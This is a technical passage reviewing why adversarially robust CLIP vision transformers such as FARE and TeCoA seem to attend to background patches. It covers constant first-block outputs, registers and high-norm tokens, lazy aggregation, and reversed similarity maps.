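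$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two layers arrange the pictures identically, apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

By this measure, ordinary CLIP's early blocks match the third to sixth blocks of the robust models, so the robust models seem to start later on work that ordinary CLIP starts at once. A first block that did nothing useful would cause a delay of about one block. The measured delay looks longer, so fine-tuning probably changed several early blocks.

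CKA shows where two models differ but not which differences make one of them robust. To find out, Nie and colleagues built hybrids by replacing ordinary CLIP's modules with FARE's, one after another from the front, and measured accuracy under attack at each step. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes, ordinary CLIP classified 0% of the attacked pictures correctly. Using FARE's embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into tokens, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Adding FARE's first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the rest of the network added little more.

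The same pattern appeared on four other datasets and with TeCoA's modules. On pictures of flowers, food and cars, which differ more from the ImageNet training data, replacing the middle and deep layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The percentages depend on the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues measured much lower robust accuracy for FARE with a stronger combination of attacks.

About two thirds of FARE's gain on Caltech256 came from the embedding layer, which has no attention, so background attention cannot explain that part. Nie and colleagues attribute it to a spectral shift in the layer's kernels, the learned patterns of weights by which it multiplies each patch. FARE's kernels respond more to low frequencies, meaning broad areas of brightness and colour, and less to fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

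Small perturbations change a smooth kernel's output proportionally less than an alternating kernel's. For example, if four neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.52, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48, a smooth kernel averages them and gives 0.50. An alternating kernel adds the first and third, subtracts the second and fourth, and divides by four, which gives 0.02. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, can move either result by that amount. This is about 3% of the smooth kernel's output but almost 80% of the alternating kernel's. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, so a model that relies on smooth kernels keeps a strong signal that small perturbations can hardly change.

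Research on other networks supports the importance of early layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the reverse experiment on convolutional networks, in which retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures removed its robustness but hardly affected its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, however, the later modules mattered more. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reports that injecting adversarial noise into the first few hidden layers during training made a convolutional network more robust, while injecting it into deeper layers helped less. In *DeepProv* (2025), a method for repairing trained networks, changing a single layer produced about 85% of the improvement that changing all layers did, and early layers gave the largest gains. None of these experiments examined attention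 to backgrounds, so they support only the claim about depth.

### A nearly constant output

The first attention module, whose attention concentrates on the background in FARE, accounts for most of the remaining gain. Nie and colleagues also examined the module's output, which is the set of vectors it adds to the tokens. They ran 300 random ImageNet photographs through each model and computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for different photographs. They then compared the photographs with a plain white image.

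| Pictures compared | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random photographs | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.985 |
| A random photograph and a plain white picture | 0.374 | 0.898 | 0.948 |

In the robust models, the first attention module gives almost the same output whatever the picture shows. If each output is the sum of a part shared by all pictures and a part specific to one picture, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, then the cosine between two pictures' outputs equals the shared part's portion of the squared length. The specific part would then be about 12% as long as the whole output for FARE, compared with about 79% for ordinary CLIP.

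The constant seems to be a response to pictures in general, and the response to white is close to it. Nie and colleagues call the constant a "white-anchor" response, but this name fits the second row of the table poorly. In both robust models, photographs resemble the white picture less than they resemble each other. If the constant were simply the response to white, photographs would resemble the white picture at least as closely as they resemble each other.

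They also call this a universal mechanism for robustness in vision-language models. TeCoA and FARE produce similar outputs, with a cosine similarity between 0.74 and 0.81, but they are not independent cases because both started from ordinary CLIP and trained on ImageNet with the same budget. The text-guided attention model of Yu, Zhang and Xu would be a useful comparison, because its training keeps the final similarity map close to that of ordinary CLIP. If its first block also gave a constant output, the mechanism would look more general.

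### How the object gets past the first block

If the first attention module gives the same output for a sheep and an airplane, the model must get its information about the object by another path. The residual connection provides one. With $z_i(x)$ for the token of patch i in picture x, $c_i$ for the constant part of the attention output and $r_i(x)$ for the small part that varies, the token after the attention step is

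$$z_i'(x)=z_i(x)+c_i+r_i(x)$$

For two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$, the constant cancels out:

$$z_i'(x_1)-z_i'(x_2)\approx z_i(x_1)-z_i(x_2)$$

Any differences between the pictures before the attention step remain after it. Suppose a patch's token is (3, 1) if the patch shows sheep and (1, 3) if it shows grass, and the module adds (4, 0) in both cases. The tokens become (7, 1) and (5, 3), so their difference is still (2, −2). Later blocks receive the features of every patch and can combine them to recognise a sheep.

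Unlike the patch tokens, the CLS token is the same for every picture before the first block, so it still contains almost no information about the picture after a constant attention output is added to it. It gets that information from the patches in later blocks. Bright patches of sky in FARE's first-layer attention map are therefore not evidence that the sky determined the answer, because that attention step adds very little information about the picture to the CLS token.

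Some attention maps include the residual connection. Attention rollout, which *ViTGuard* (2024) uses to detect attacks, replaces each layer's attention matrix W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents what each token keeps, and then multiplies these matrices across the layers. Equal weights would still overstate attention's contribution in FARE's first block, because nearly all the information specific to the picture passes through the residual connection.

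Nie and colleagues tested this explanation indirectly when they built a defence called R-Adapt. It leaves ordinary CLIP's parameters unchanged, blurs the picture slightly and alters the first attention output h as follows:

$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

A is a fixed array, the same for every picture. In one version, A comes from running a white picture through FARE's first attention module, with α set to 1.2 and β to 0, so the first attention output contains no information about the current picture. The model still had an average clean accuracy of 64.5% over 16 datasets, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP. The first attention step is therefore mostly unnecessary for recognising objects, as the equation for the residual connection suggests.

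The residual connection also carries the perturbation forward, since the attacker has changed the token $z_i$ itself. A constant attention output only prevents the first attention step from spreading or amplifying that change. The embedding layer has to weaken the change beforehand, which may be why the embedding layer and background attention work better together. The word "filter" therefore describes FARE's embedding layer better than its background attention.

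### Whether the background has to be white

Nie and colleagues suggest that white regions absorb perturbations. If so, the location of the attention would itself protect the model. To a first approximation, a perturbation changes the output of an attention head in two ways:

$$\Delta o\approx\sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j+\sum_j \Delta a_j\,v_j$$

The first sum comes from changes to the values $v_j$ of the patches, and the second from changes to the attention weights $a_j$.

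White patches have no obvious advantage in the first sum. The embedding layer is linear, so a given perturbation shifts a patch's token by the same amount whether the patch shows white sky or wool. The budget applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can make the most harmful change to every patch at once. Since the attention weights add up to one, the total change is about the same whichever patches receive the most weight.

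Two details complicate this. First, an attacker cannot make white pixels brighter or black pixels darker, which halves the range of possible changes to each. Second, layer normalisation makes a fixed change matter less in a token with large entries. CLIP subtracts an average colour from each pixel before the embedding, so white becomes a large positive number, black a large negative one and mid-grey almost zero. Both details suggest that black backgrounds would protect the model about as well as white ones, and that grey backgrounds would do worse.

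The second sum favours any uniform area. The changes in the weights add up to zero, so moving weight from one patch to another has no effect if both have the same value. An attacker achieves nothing by shifting attention within a clear white sky, a black curtain or a grey wall.

Nie and colleagues used only white pictures. A control experiment would test FARE with plain black and grey pictures, and with photographs in which only the colour of the background has changed. If all three colours gave the same output, uniformity would be the important property. If only white worked, FARE would have learned a bias towards bright regions that neither argument explains.

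*PatchGuard* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies in pictures, includes a theoretical argument that attention is more robust when each token attends to many others. In its experiments, adversarial training spread attention more widely. FARE's concentration on blank areas seems to conflict with this, but the argument assumes a limit on the total size of the perturbation across the picture. Spreading attention evenly over n patches reduces the worst change in the first sum by a factor of √n under that limit, but makes no difference to that sum under the per-pixel limit that FARE trains against.

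There is also a more deflationary possibility, which is that the location hardly matters. CLIP's attention layers include learned constants, called biases, so the output has the form

$$o=\sum_j a_jv_j+b$$

where b is the same for every picture. If the values are small compared with b, the output will be nearly constant wherever the weights fall. The alternative is that the values are large but the attention always finds patches with the same value, such as white ones. In that case, photographs without any white area should produce noticeably different outputs. A random sample of 300 photographs must contain many of these, and the average similarity was still 0.985. This favours the explanation based on biases and small values, though measuring the values in FARE would be a much better test.

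Ordinary transformers sometimes attend to tokens that have little effect on the output. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) describes attention heads that place most of their weight on uninformative tokens, such as punctuation in text or background patches in images. These tokens have small value vectors, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The paper hypothesises that this lets a head leave a token unchanged even though its attention weights must add up to one. FARE's first block may do something similar. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an output can have a nearly constant direction and still be too small to matter.

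R-Adapt shows that a model can get the protection without attending to any white region. When β is 0, the output of the first attention step does not depend on the current picture, so no patch in that picture can absorb a perturbation there. The researchers also adjusted the array A by training it on 2,000 attacked pictures. The defence worked about as well, even though A no longer matched the response to white. But they did not test whether the block could add nothing. When they varied α, they set β to 1 − α or 0, whichever was larger, so reducing α to zero would have restored ordinary attention instead of removing it.

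### What the Shapley values support

Nie and colleagues also tried to identify which attention heads in FARE's first block make it robust. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's credit is the gain it brings, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join.

In the ablation of R-Adapt on Caltech256, each component's gain depends on the order in which they are added. Under attack, CLIP's accuracy was 0% without any defence, 57.5% with the blur, 44.2% with the fixed array and 82.5% with both. The array adds 44.2 points if it comes first and 25.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 34.6. The blur's is 47.9, and the two add up to 82.5. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the array added only 16.3 points by itself but 41.0 after the blur. The hybrids of CLIP and FARE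 were tested in only one order, with the embedding layer first, so the 25.7 points gained from the attention module might have been different in another order.

For the set H of n attention heads, with v(S) for the robust accuracy when only the heads in S are active, the credit for head h is

$$s_h=\sum_{S\subseteq H\setminus\{h\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\big]$$

Nie and colleagues calculated these values on attacked Caltech256 pictures. The heads with the highest values concentrated on pure white regions. A few heads had negative values, which means they made the model less robust. Their attention was more diffuse and followed objects, as in ordinary CLIP.

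The researchers call this "causal evidence" that suppressing object textures in favour of stable regions is one of the main sources of early robustness. They switched heads on and off and measured the effect, which supports a causal claim about the heads, at least for attacked pictures from this dataset. But they did not intervene on where the heads attend. They only observed that the most useful heads attend to white regions. Those heads may also have the most constant outputs, and that constancy, rather than the attention to white, could cause the robustness.

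The result also depends on what replaces a switched-off head's output. If a head's output is constant, replacing it with zero removes an offset that the later layers have adapted to, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. A better test would replace each head's output with its average over many pictures. If the model stayed robust, its robustness would not depend on what those heads attend to in the current picture. A second test would force a head's attention weights onto the object and measure whether robustness falls.

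### Evidence from other transformers

The finding concerns only the first attention module in models derived from CLIP. Attention in later layers of other robust transformers can look quite different. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, examined the CLS token's attention in the last block of DeiT-S, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In the ordinary version, the six heads' attention maps were mostly sparse and similar. In the adversarially trained version, attention concentrated on the object, and different heads covered different parts of it. They found much the same in XCiT, a related design. Their evidence consists of example pictures, with no scores for where the attention falls.

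They also tested, in effect, which parts of the image the prediction depends on. For each 16 by 16 pixel square, they searched for the content that would most damage the prediction. In the adversarially trained networks, the most damaging squares lay over features specific to the class, but the ordinary networks showed no such pattern. At least in these robust models, the prediction seems to depend mainly on the object.

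This is consistent with the observations of FARE. A model could have a nearly constant first block and still gather information from the object in its last block, as the filtering explanation predicts. But Croce and Hein did not examine the first block of DeiT-S, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training produces the same early pattern outside CLIP. R-Adapt also made Qwen3-VL, which has a different image encoder, more robust. So a fixed first attention output can protect another design, but this does not show that adversarial training would produce such an output.

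Early layers of ordinary vision transformers already depend less on the picture than later layers in some respects. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found that the importance of each head varies more between pictures in the higher layers. Adversarial fine-tuning may strengthen this tendency, although ordinary CLIP's similarity of 0.37 shows that its first block still responds strongly to the picture.

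Background patches with unusually large internal values cannot explain FARE's pattern, although Gong and colleagues partly blamed them for poor attention maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to trace how such patches arise in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The large values appeared after the sixth layer, and strong attention from the CLS token followed them, whereas FARE attends to the background in the first layer.

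A model that filters out small perturbations is not necessarily robust to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of how such models handle natural variation in pictures, found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. A constant first block might contribute to this by discarding fine detail. The changes to the deeper layers, which lowered accuracy on flowers, food and cars, might also contribute.

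No independent group seems to have repeated the measurements of FARE's first block. In March 2026, the code page for *R-Adapt* listed the code as "coming soon", but researchers can check the main finding without it because Schlarmann and colleagues have published their FARE and TeCoA models. Anyone can run photographs through the first attention module and compare the outputs, and could test black and grey pictures as well as the white one.

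## The case that background patches carry information about the object

Patches have not yet exchanged information in FARE's first layer, so object information copied into the background patches cannot explain the first-layer maps. In later layers, however, the model may collect information about the sheep by attending to the grass.

### What an attention weight delivers

One attention head gives the CLS token the sum $\sum_i a_iv_i$. As a simplification, suppose the class score depends on this sum through a fixed list of weights $w_y$. Each patch then has a single number $e_i=w_y\cdot v_i$, its evidence for class y per unit of attention, and the head adds

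$$w_y\cdot\sum_i a_iv_i=\sum_i a_ie_i$$

In a picture with two patches, an attention head might give the grass a weight of 0.9 and the sheep 0.1. The sheep patch has a value of 1 for the class "sheep". If the grass patch has a value of 0, the head adds 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 to the score for "sheep". If earlier layers have copied information about the sheep into the grass token and given it a value of 0.8, the head adds 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, although the attention map is the same.

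The grass could also have a value of 0.8 without any copying, if the model has learned that sheep usually stand on grass. Removing one patch from the picture before the first layer, so that the other gets all the attention, gives these scores:

| What the grass token holds | Whole picture | Sheep removed | Grass removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the class | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Information copied from the sheep | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |
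| Evidence from the grass itself | 0.82 | 0.8 | 1 |

Removing the sheep from the image distinguishes information copied from the sheep from evidence in the grass itself, because it leaves no sheep to copy from. Removing the grass gives the same score in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

### High-norm tokens and registers

The idea that transformers store information in background patches goes back to Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They investigated bright spots on plain background in the attention maps of large vision transformers, focusing mainly on DINOv2, a family of models trained on unlabelled images. The tokens at these spots had a norm, or vector length, about ten times that of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, about 2.4% of tokens had these high norms. They began to stand out around layer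 15, and only after the first third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the model could discard local detail without losing much information.

To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's tokens. High-norm tokens held less information about their own patch. A probe could work out a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. They held more information about the whole picture, as the accuracy of probes that saw a single token from each picture shows:

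| Task | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Types of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Models of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

So a token from a patch of sky could identify an aircraft almost as well as the CLS token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet test in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found larger gaps between high-norm and ordinary tokens. High-norm tokens reached 68.3% accuracy in the largest DINOv2 model, compared with 50.0% for ordinary ones, and 69.5% compared with 59.2% in a version of OpenCLIP.

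Their replication also limits the claim. In PVT, a transformer that reduces the picture's resolution in stages, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying pictures. In one DINOv2 model, some bright spots in the attention map did not have an unusual norm. A bright background patch is therefore not enough to show that a model stores information there.

Another weakness of probes is that they can find information the model never uses. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) trained probes on every token position and layer of a vision transformer. The probes could often recover the class, but their scores did not reliably predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

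To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no patch and that the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. The registers took over the role of those patches. On the aircraft task, a probe reached 73.3% with high-norm patches in a model without registers, and 71.1% with the register in a model with one.

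Registers made little difference to classification. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the accuracy of two other models barely changed. A method that locates objects from DINOv2's features improved far more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. A classifier seems to work about as well whether it keeps global information in a patch of sky or in a separate token.

The position of the high-norm tokens is partly arbitrary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces them to a small set of neurons. The researchers could make high-norm tokens appear at any patch they chose by editing these neurons' activity, without retraining the model.

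### Stored information or a constant

Some researchers think that high-norm tokens do not store information about the picture. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the view that their large values act as bias terms, which stay nearly the same for every input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, cite a supporting experiment by Sun and colleagues (2024). When Sun and colleagues set the largest values in a network to zero, its performance fell sharply, but it barely changed when they replaced each value with its average over many inputs.

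*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how both views can be right. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the register token with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between pictures. A few huge entries dominate this cosine, so the token can look constant even if its smaller entries vary. The tokens (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), for example, have a cosine of 0.9999, although the cosine of their last two entries alone is 0. Layer normalisation shrinks the huge entries before the next attention step, and the layer can then use the smaller ones, which may depend on the picture. FARE's nearly constant first attention output also needs to be checked for small entries that vary between pictures, because its similarity of 0.985 is also a cosine.

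The case is weaker for CLIP. Darcet and colleagues found that the high-norm patches in an OpenCLIP model stood out in the keys and queries, which determine the attention weights, but not in the values, which determine what the CLS token receives. In CLIP, a high-norm patch may therefore attract attention without passing anything unusual to the CLS token. It could still pass on ordinary information about the object, so this result does not rule out copying.

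### When patches contribute little to the last layer

Lappe and Giese also tested how well a last-layer attention map reflects the model's output. In a model with registers, the CLS token after the attention step is

$$o_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_iv_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_jv_j+o_{\text{prev}}$$

where $o_{\text{prev}}$ is what the CLS token already held (its own attention to itself is left out here). A heat map over the picture shows only the weights in the first sum.

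In one experiment, the attention to either the registers or the patches was set to zero in the last layer, and the result was compared with the full attention output using centred kernel alignment. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones they no longer matched it well, and in the largest the registers alone matched it better. For one picture, the patch part of the largest model's output had a cosine of −0.009 with the total. The attention map for this picture looked clean, but the weights it showed had almost no effect on the direction of the output.

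Models without registers can have the same problem. In the largest DINOv2 model, $o_{\text{prev}}$ dominated because the CLS token was nearly complete before the last layer, and the patches supplied only small corrections.

These findings support the claim that information about an object can reach the output from outside the object's own patches. But they make the attention map a less useful guide to where that information is, since registers and the CLS token have no position in the image. The smaller models did not show the effect, so it probably doesn't explain attention to the background in models of ordinary size.

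### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

Shi and colleagues argue that background maps have a more general cause than high-norm tokens. Their Patch Score measures how closely the final token of a patch, $x_p$, matches the CLS token, Q:

$$S_p=\frac{x_p\cdot Q}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert Q\rVert}$$

For convolutional networks, which have no CLS token, they use the average of the final features as Q. Their second measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of pictures in which the patch with the highest Patch Score falls inside the object's box. They calculate it on ImageNet pictures with a single annotated object. The 42.7% and 68.4% quoted earlier are Point-in-Box scores.

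| Training | ResNet (convolutional) | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Pictures and text (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Pictures only (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | Not tested |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise the scores. The DINO transformer had no high-norm tokens, and it also scored low. High-norm tokens therefore can't be the main cause of the low scores.

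Shi and colleagues attribute the scores to what they call lazy aggregation. A training label applies to the whole picture and does not mark where the object is. Most patches show background, and attention lets every patch exchange information with every other. They propose that the model can lower its training loss most easily by spreading information about the object into the many background patches and collecting it from there.

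The measure may account for part of the result. If every sheep token in the 4 by 4 picture with 4 sheep patches and 12 grass patches is (1, 0) and every grass token is (0, 1), no information has moved between them. If the global token is the average of all 16, it is (0.25, 0.75). Its cosine is 0.95 with grass and 0.32 with sheep because there is more grass. A classifier that uses only the first number of the global token still gets all its evidence from the sheep. The ResNets also use an average and score much higher, so the number of background patches cannot be the whole explanation. But the example shows that a high Patch Score can occur without any copied information.

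*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that some entries are large only in patch tokens or only in the CLS token, and that layer normalisation can push the two types of token apart. The cosine between a patch token and the CLS token therefore partly reflects token type, which is another reason to interpret it with caution.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, scored patches differently, by applying the model's class head to each patch token as if it were the CLS token. In most classifiers they used tokens from the layer before the last, because training does not constrain the final patch tokens. By this measure, an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored the object above the background in 98.7% of pictures. The figure was 1.4% for the small version of DeiT, another transformer classifier, 92.2%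 for the base version, and 2.0% for a CLIP model of the same size. Whether the map favours the background thus depends heavily on the measure and the model, and is a weak indicator of accuracy.

### The masking probe

In the masking test mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues removed the patches with the highest Patch Scores from the input picture. Accuracy did not fall even when they removed 70% of the patches, and in one case it rose by 1.2%. When they instead removed the 70% with the lowest scores, accuracy fell by up to 60%. Most of the low-scoring patches showed the object.

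In their introduction, Shi and colleagues take this result as support for the idea that the model relies on background evidence. This is hard to accept, because a model that needed the background patches should do worse without them. Later they suggest a second interpretation, that information about the object has spread into the background patches. That may be true, but the probe doesn't show it. The mask removes the patches before the first layer, so the model can't copy anything into them. Its accuracy shows that it can recognise the object without such copies, but not whether it uses them when they are available.

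Averaging sheep and grass tokens produces the same pattern without copying. The grass patches have the highest Patch Scores, but removing them changes the average from (0.25, 0.75) to (1, 0), which strengthens the evidence for "sheep". Removing the sheep patches leaves no evidence for "sheep". The masking result is therefore as compatible with a map that highlights the wrong patches as it is with copied information.

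A better test would leave the picture intact and replace the high-scoring tokens with their averages over many other pictures, after the middle layers have had time to copy information. In the two-patch example, this would reduce the score from 0.82 to 0.10 if the grass token held copied information, assuming the average token contains no information about sheep. If the grass token held no information about the class, the score would stay at 0.10.

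### Changing the patches and the attention

Shi and colleagues also trained new models to test the two supposed causes of lazy aggregation. To reduce the number of background patches, they increased the patch size from 16 by 16 to 28 by 28 pixels. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

However, larger patches are also more likely to hit the box by chance. The proportion of background patches fell by about 10%. If it was 60% before, it would now be 50% if the 10% means percentage points, or 54% if it means a relative change. A patch picked at random would then fall on the object 6 to 10 points more often, and the measured gain was 8 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the model changed how it handles the background.

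In the second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced global attention in a smaller transformer with attention inside small windows, so that a patch could exchange information only with nearby patches.

| Layers with window attention | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

This experiment is better evidence for copying because it blocks the long-range attention that copying depends on, without changing the patch size. The fall in accuracy suggests that long-range exchange helps the model, but it doesn't show what the patches exchange. Sheep patches may pass information to the grass patches, or the model may need long-range attention to combine a head and a tail into one animal.

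The timing is harder to reconcile with copying. In another training run, Point-in-Box started at about 0.42 and ended at about 0.44, while accuracy rose steadily. Shi and colleagues conclude that information spreads into the background from the start of training. But a model that can hardly recognise a sheep early in training has little information about sheep to spread. The low score at that stage may be due more to the size of the boxes and the number of background patches than to anything the model has learned.

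### Whether lazy aggregation is a defect

Shi and colleagues regard lazy aggregation as a defect and propose a fix called LaSt-ViT. It replaces the usual CLS token with an average over selected patches, chosen separately for each channel j, meaning each entry of the token. The method smooths every patch token across its channels, which gives $\hat x_{ij}$ for patch i, and computes a stability score:

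$$s_{ij}=\frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij}-x_{ij}|+c}$$

Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when smoothing barely changes the value. For each channel, the model averages the K patches with the highest scores. Shi and colleagues expect these to be object patches because they think an object's features vary less across channels than a background's. They don't derive this from theory, and the order of channels in a network has no obvious meaning, so it is unclear why smoothing across them should pick out objects.

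LaSt-ViT does change the maps. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for the transformer trained on labels, and from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP. The effect on other tasks depended strongly on whether they required a location. Shi and colleagues trained several versions of a CLIP-type model with 196 patches and tested each on ImageNet classification and on segmentation, the task of labelling every part of a picture:

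| How the model forms its global token | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7% |
| Highest value in each channel | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| LaSt-ViT, 98 patches | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| LaSt-ViT, all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% |

Segmentation improved sevenfold, while classification gained 0.4 percentage points. Simply taking the highest value in each channel produced most of the segmentation gain, so the smoothing step is probably not the main cause. The important change seems to be that the model selects some patches instead of averaging them all.

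Lazy aggregation is therefore a defect for tasks that use patch tokens, such as segmentation, finding objects without labels, and detecting objects from a text description. On one detection benchmark, LaSt-ViT nearly doubled the score for categories absent from the detector's training, from 17.5 to 33.3. The table shows hardly any loss of accuracy in naming the main object in a picture. The label-trained model gained more, from 59.1% to 64.8%, but plain averaging of its patches gave 64.3%.

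Schaffer and colleagues go further and question whether these patch tokens need fixing. Training rewards the correct output for the whole picture and doesn't require each patch token to match the class of whatever it shows. They prove that a toy one-layer transformer can apply the best possible classification rule with many different sets of weights. Depending on the set, the resulting maps can highlight either the object or the background.

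### Removing the object

Vilas and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether background patches receive their information from the object. They applied the class head of an ordinary vision transformer to its patch tokens and counted how often the correct class ranked first. They used human-drawn outlines to separate object tokens from background tokens. After the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 71.9% of object tokens and 56.2% of background tokens.

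They then removed the object patches from the input, and the figure for background tokens fell from 56.2% to 38.7%. About a third of the tokens' success therefore seems to have depended on the presence of the object, which fits the idea of copying. The other two thirds remained, which suggests that the model had learned to associate the background itself with the class. However, the object may still have contributed to some of that remainder. The patches were 32 pixels wide, so those at the object's edge may still have shown part of it, and the gap left by the missing patches could have revealed its shape.

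In another experiment, Vilas and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to each other, and the figure for all patch tokens fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, close to chance for a model with 1,000 classes. Blocking only the attention from patches to the CLS token made no difference, so the patches had not obtained the class from that token. Patches therefore need to exchange information to represent the class. But the object patches failed as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate copying from object to background. Such a drastic change may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

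Another limitation is that Vilas and colleagues measured the final patch tokens, which the CLS token never reads. Their results show that background patches can hold information about the object, but how much of the final answer passes through those patches is unknown.

### Evidence from robust transformers

None of the models in these experiments on patches and registers was adversarially trained, so applying the results to robust models assumes that adversarial training preserves how a transformer stores information. There is some evidence against this. Croce and Hein noted that the last-layer attention maps of their robust transformers resemble those of DINO, one of the few transformers without high-norm tokens. But Gong and colleagues still found background patches with unusually large values in CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning. Neither study tested what the background tokens contained.

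Research on large activations and robustness mostly concerns a different role for them. Fahradyan and colleagues studied networks with ordinary training that became more robust after long training, and found that a few very large activations appeared at about the same time. Their explanation uses the fact that many networks apply a different linear formula in different regions of their input space. The distance from a token x to the boundary set by one neuron, with weights w and bias b, is

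$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If one entry of x is huge and w does not cancel it, this distance is large, so a small perturbation is less likely to push the token across the boundary into a region where the network behaves differently.

They tested this by setting the four largest activations to zero in a small vision transformer. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, whereas zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 38.8%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the effect may be damage to the network. In another small transformer, the large values they show are in the CLS token. These results suggest that large activations may help keep a model stable, but they are not evidence that background patches store information about the object.

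Extra tokens can also serve as a defence. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned tokens to an existing transformer to make its features more robust to attack, whereas registers are meant to give cleaner features.

No published study seems to have tested whether the background tokens of an adversarially trained transformer hold information copied from the object. Researchers could test this with the public FARE and TeCoA models by removing the object from the picture and measuring how well the background tokens in later layers still match the description of the correct class. Replacing those tokens with average ones in an intact picture would show whether the model's answer depends on them.

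## The case that the map, not the model, is reversed

A map can also highlight the grass because the quantity it shows has little to do with the answer. The model is then using the sheep, no information about the sheep needs to have moved into the grass, and the problem is the choice of map. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary CLIP. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first systematic account of CLIP maps that highlight the background. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced CLIP Surgery, which corrects the maps without retraining the model.

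### Opposite visualisation

Both papers start from the similarity map, which compares each final patch embedding with the description of a class. They call the problem "opposite visualization", because the map is dark on the object and bright around it. To measure it, they introduced the mean score contrast (mSC). With $M_i$ for the map's value at position i, O for the object and B for the background,

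$$\mathrm{mSC}=\operatorname{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}M_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}M_i\Big)$$

where the mean runs over pictures and classes. A negative score means that the background is brighter on average. Since these maps always run from 0 to 1, the score shows the direction of a difference better than its size. If every sheep patch had a value of 0.20 and every grass patch 0.21, the mSC would be −100%.

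In the 2023 tests, Li and colleagues computed similarity maps for five versions of CLIP, two with ResNets and three with vision transformers. All five had a negative mSC on all four datasets, between −9.9% and −27.9%. So the reversal is not limited to transformers, although CLIP's ResNets also end in an attention layer.

Both papers also count Grad-CAM and Bi-Modal, which combines attention weights with gradients, among the methods that give poor maps of CLIP. But only some of these maps are truly reversed, according to the papers' scores. On VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM scored −14.5% for a transformer but 1.8% for a ResNet. Bi-Modal scored 6.8% for the transformer, which means it slightly favoured the object, so its maps were weak but not reversed.

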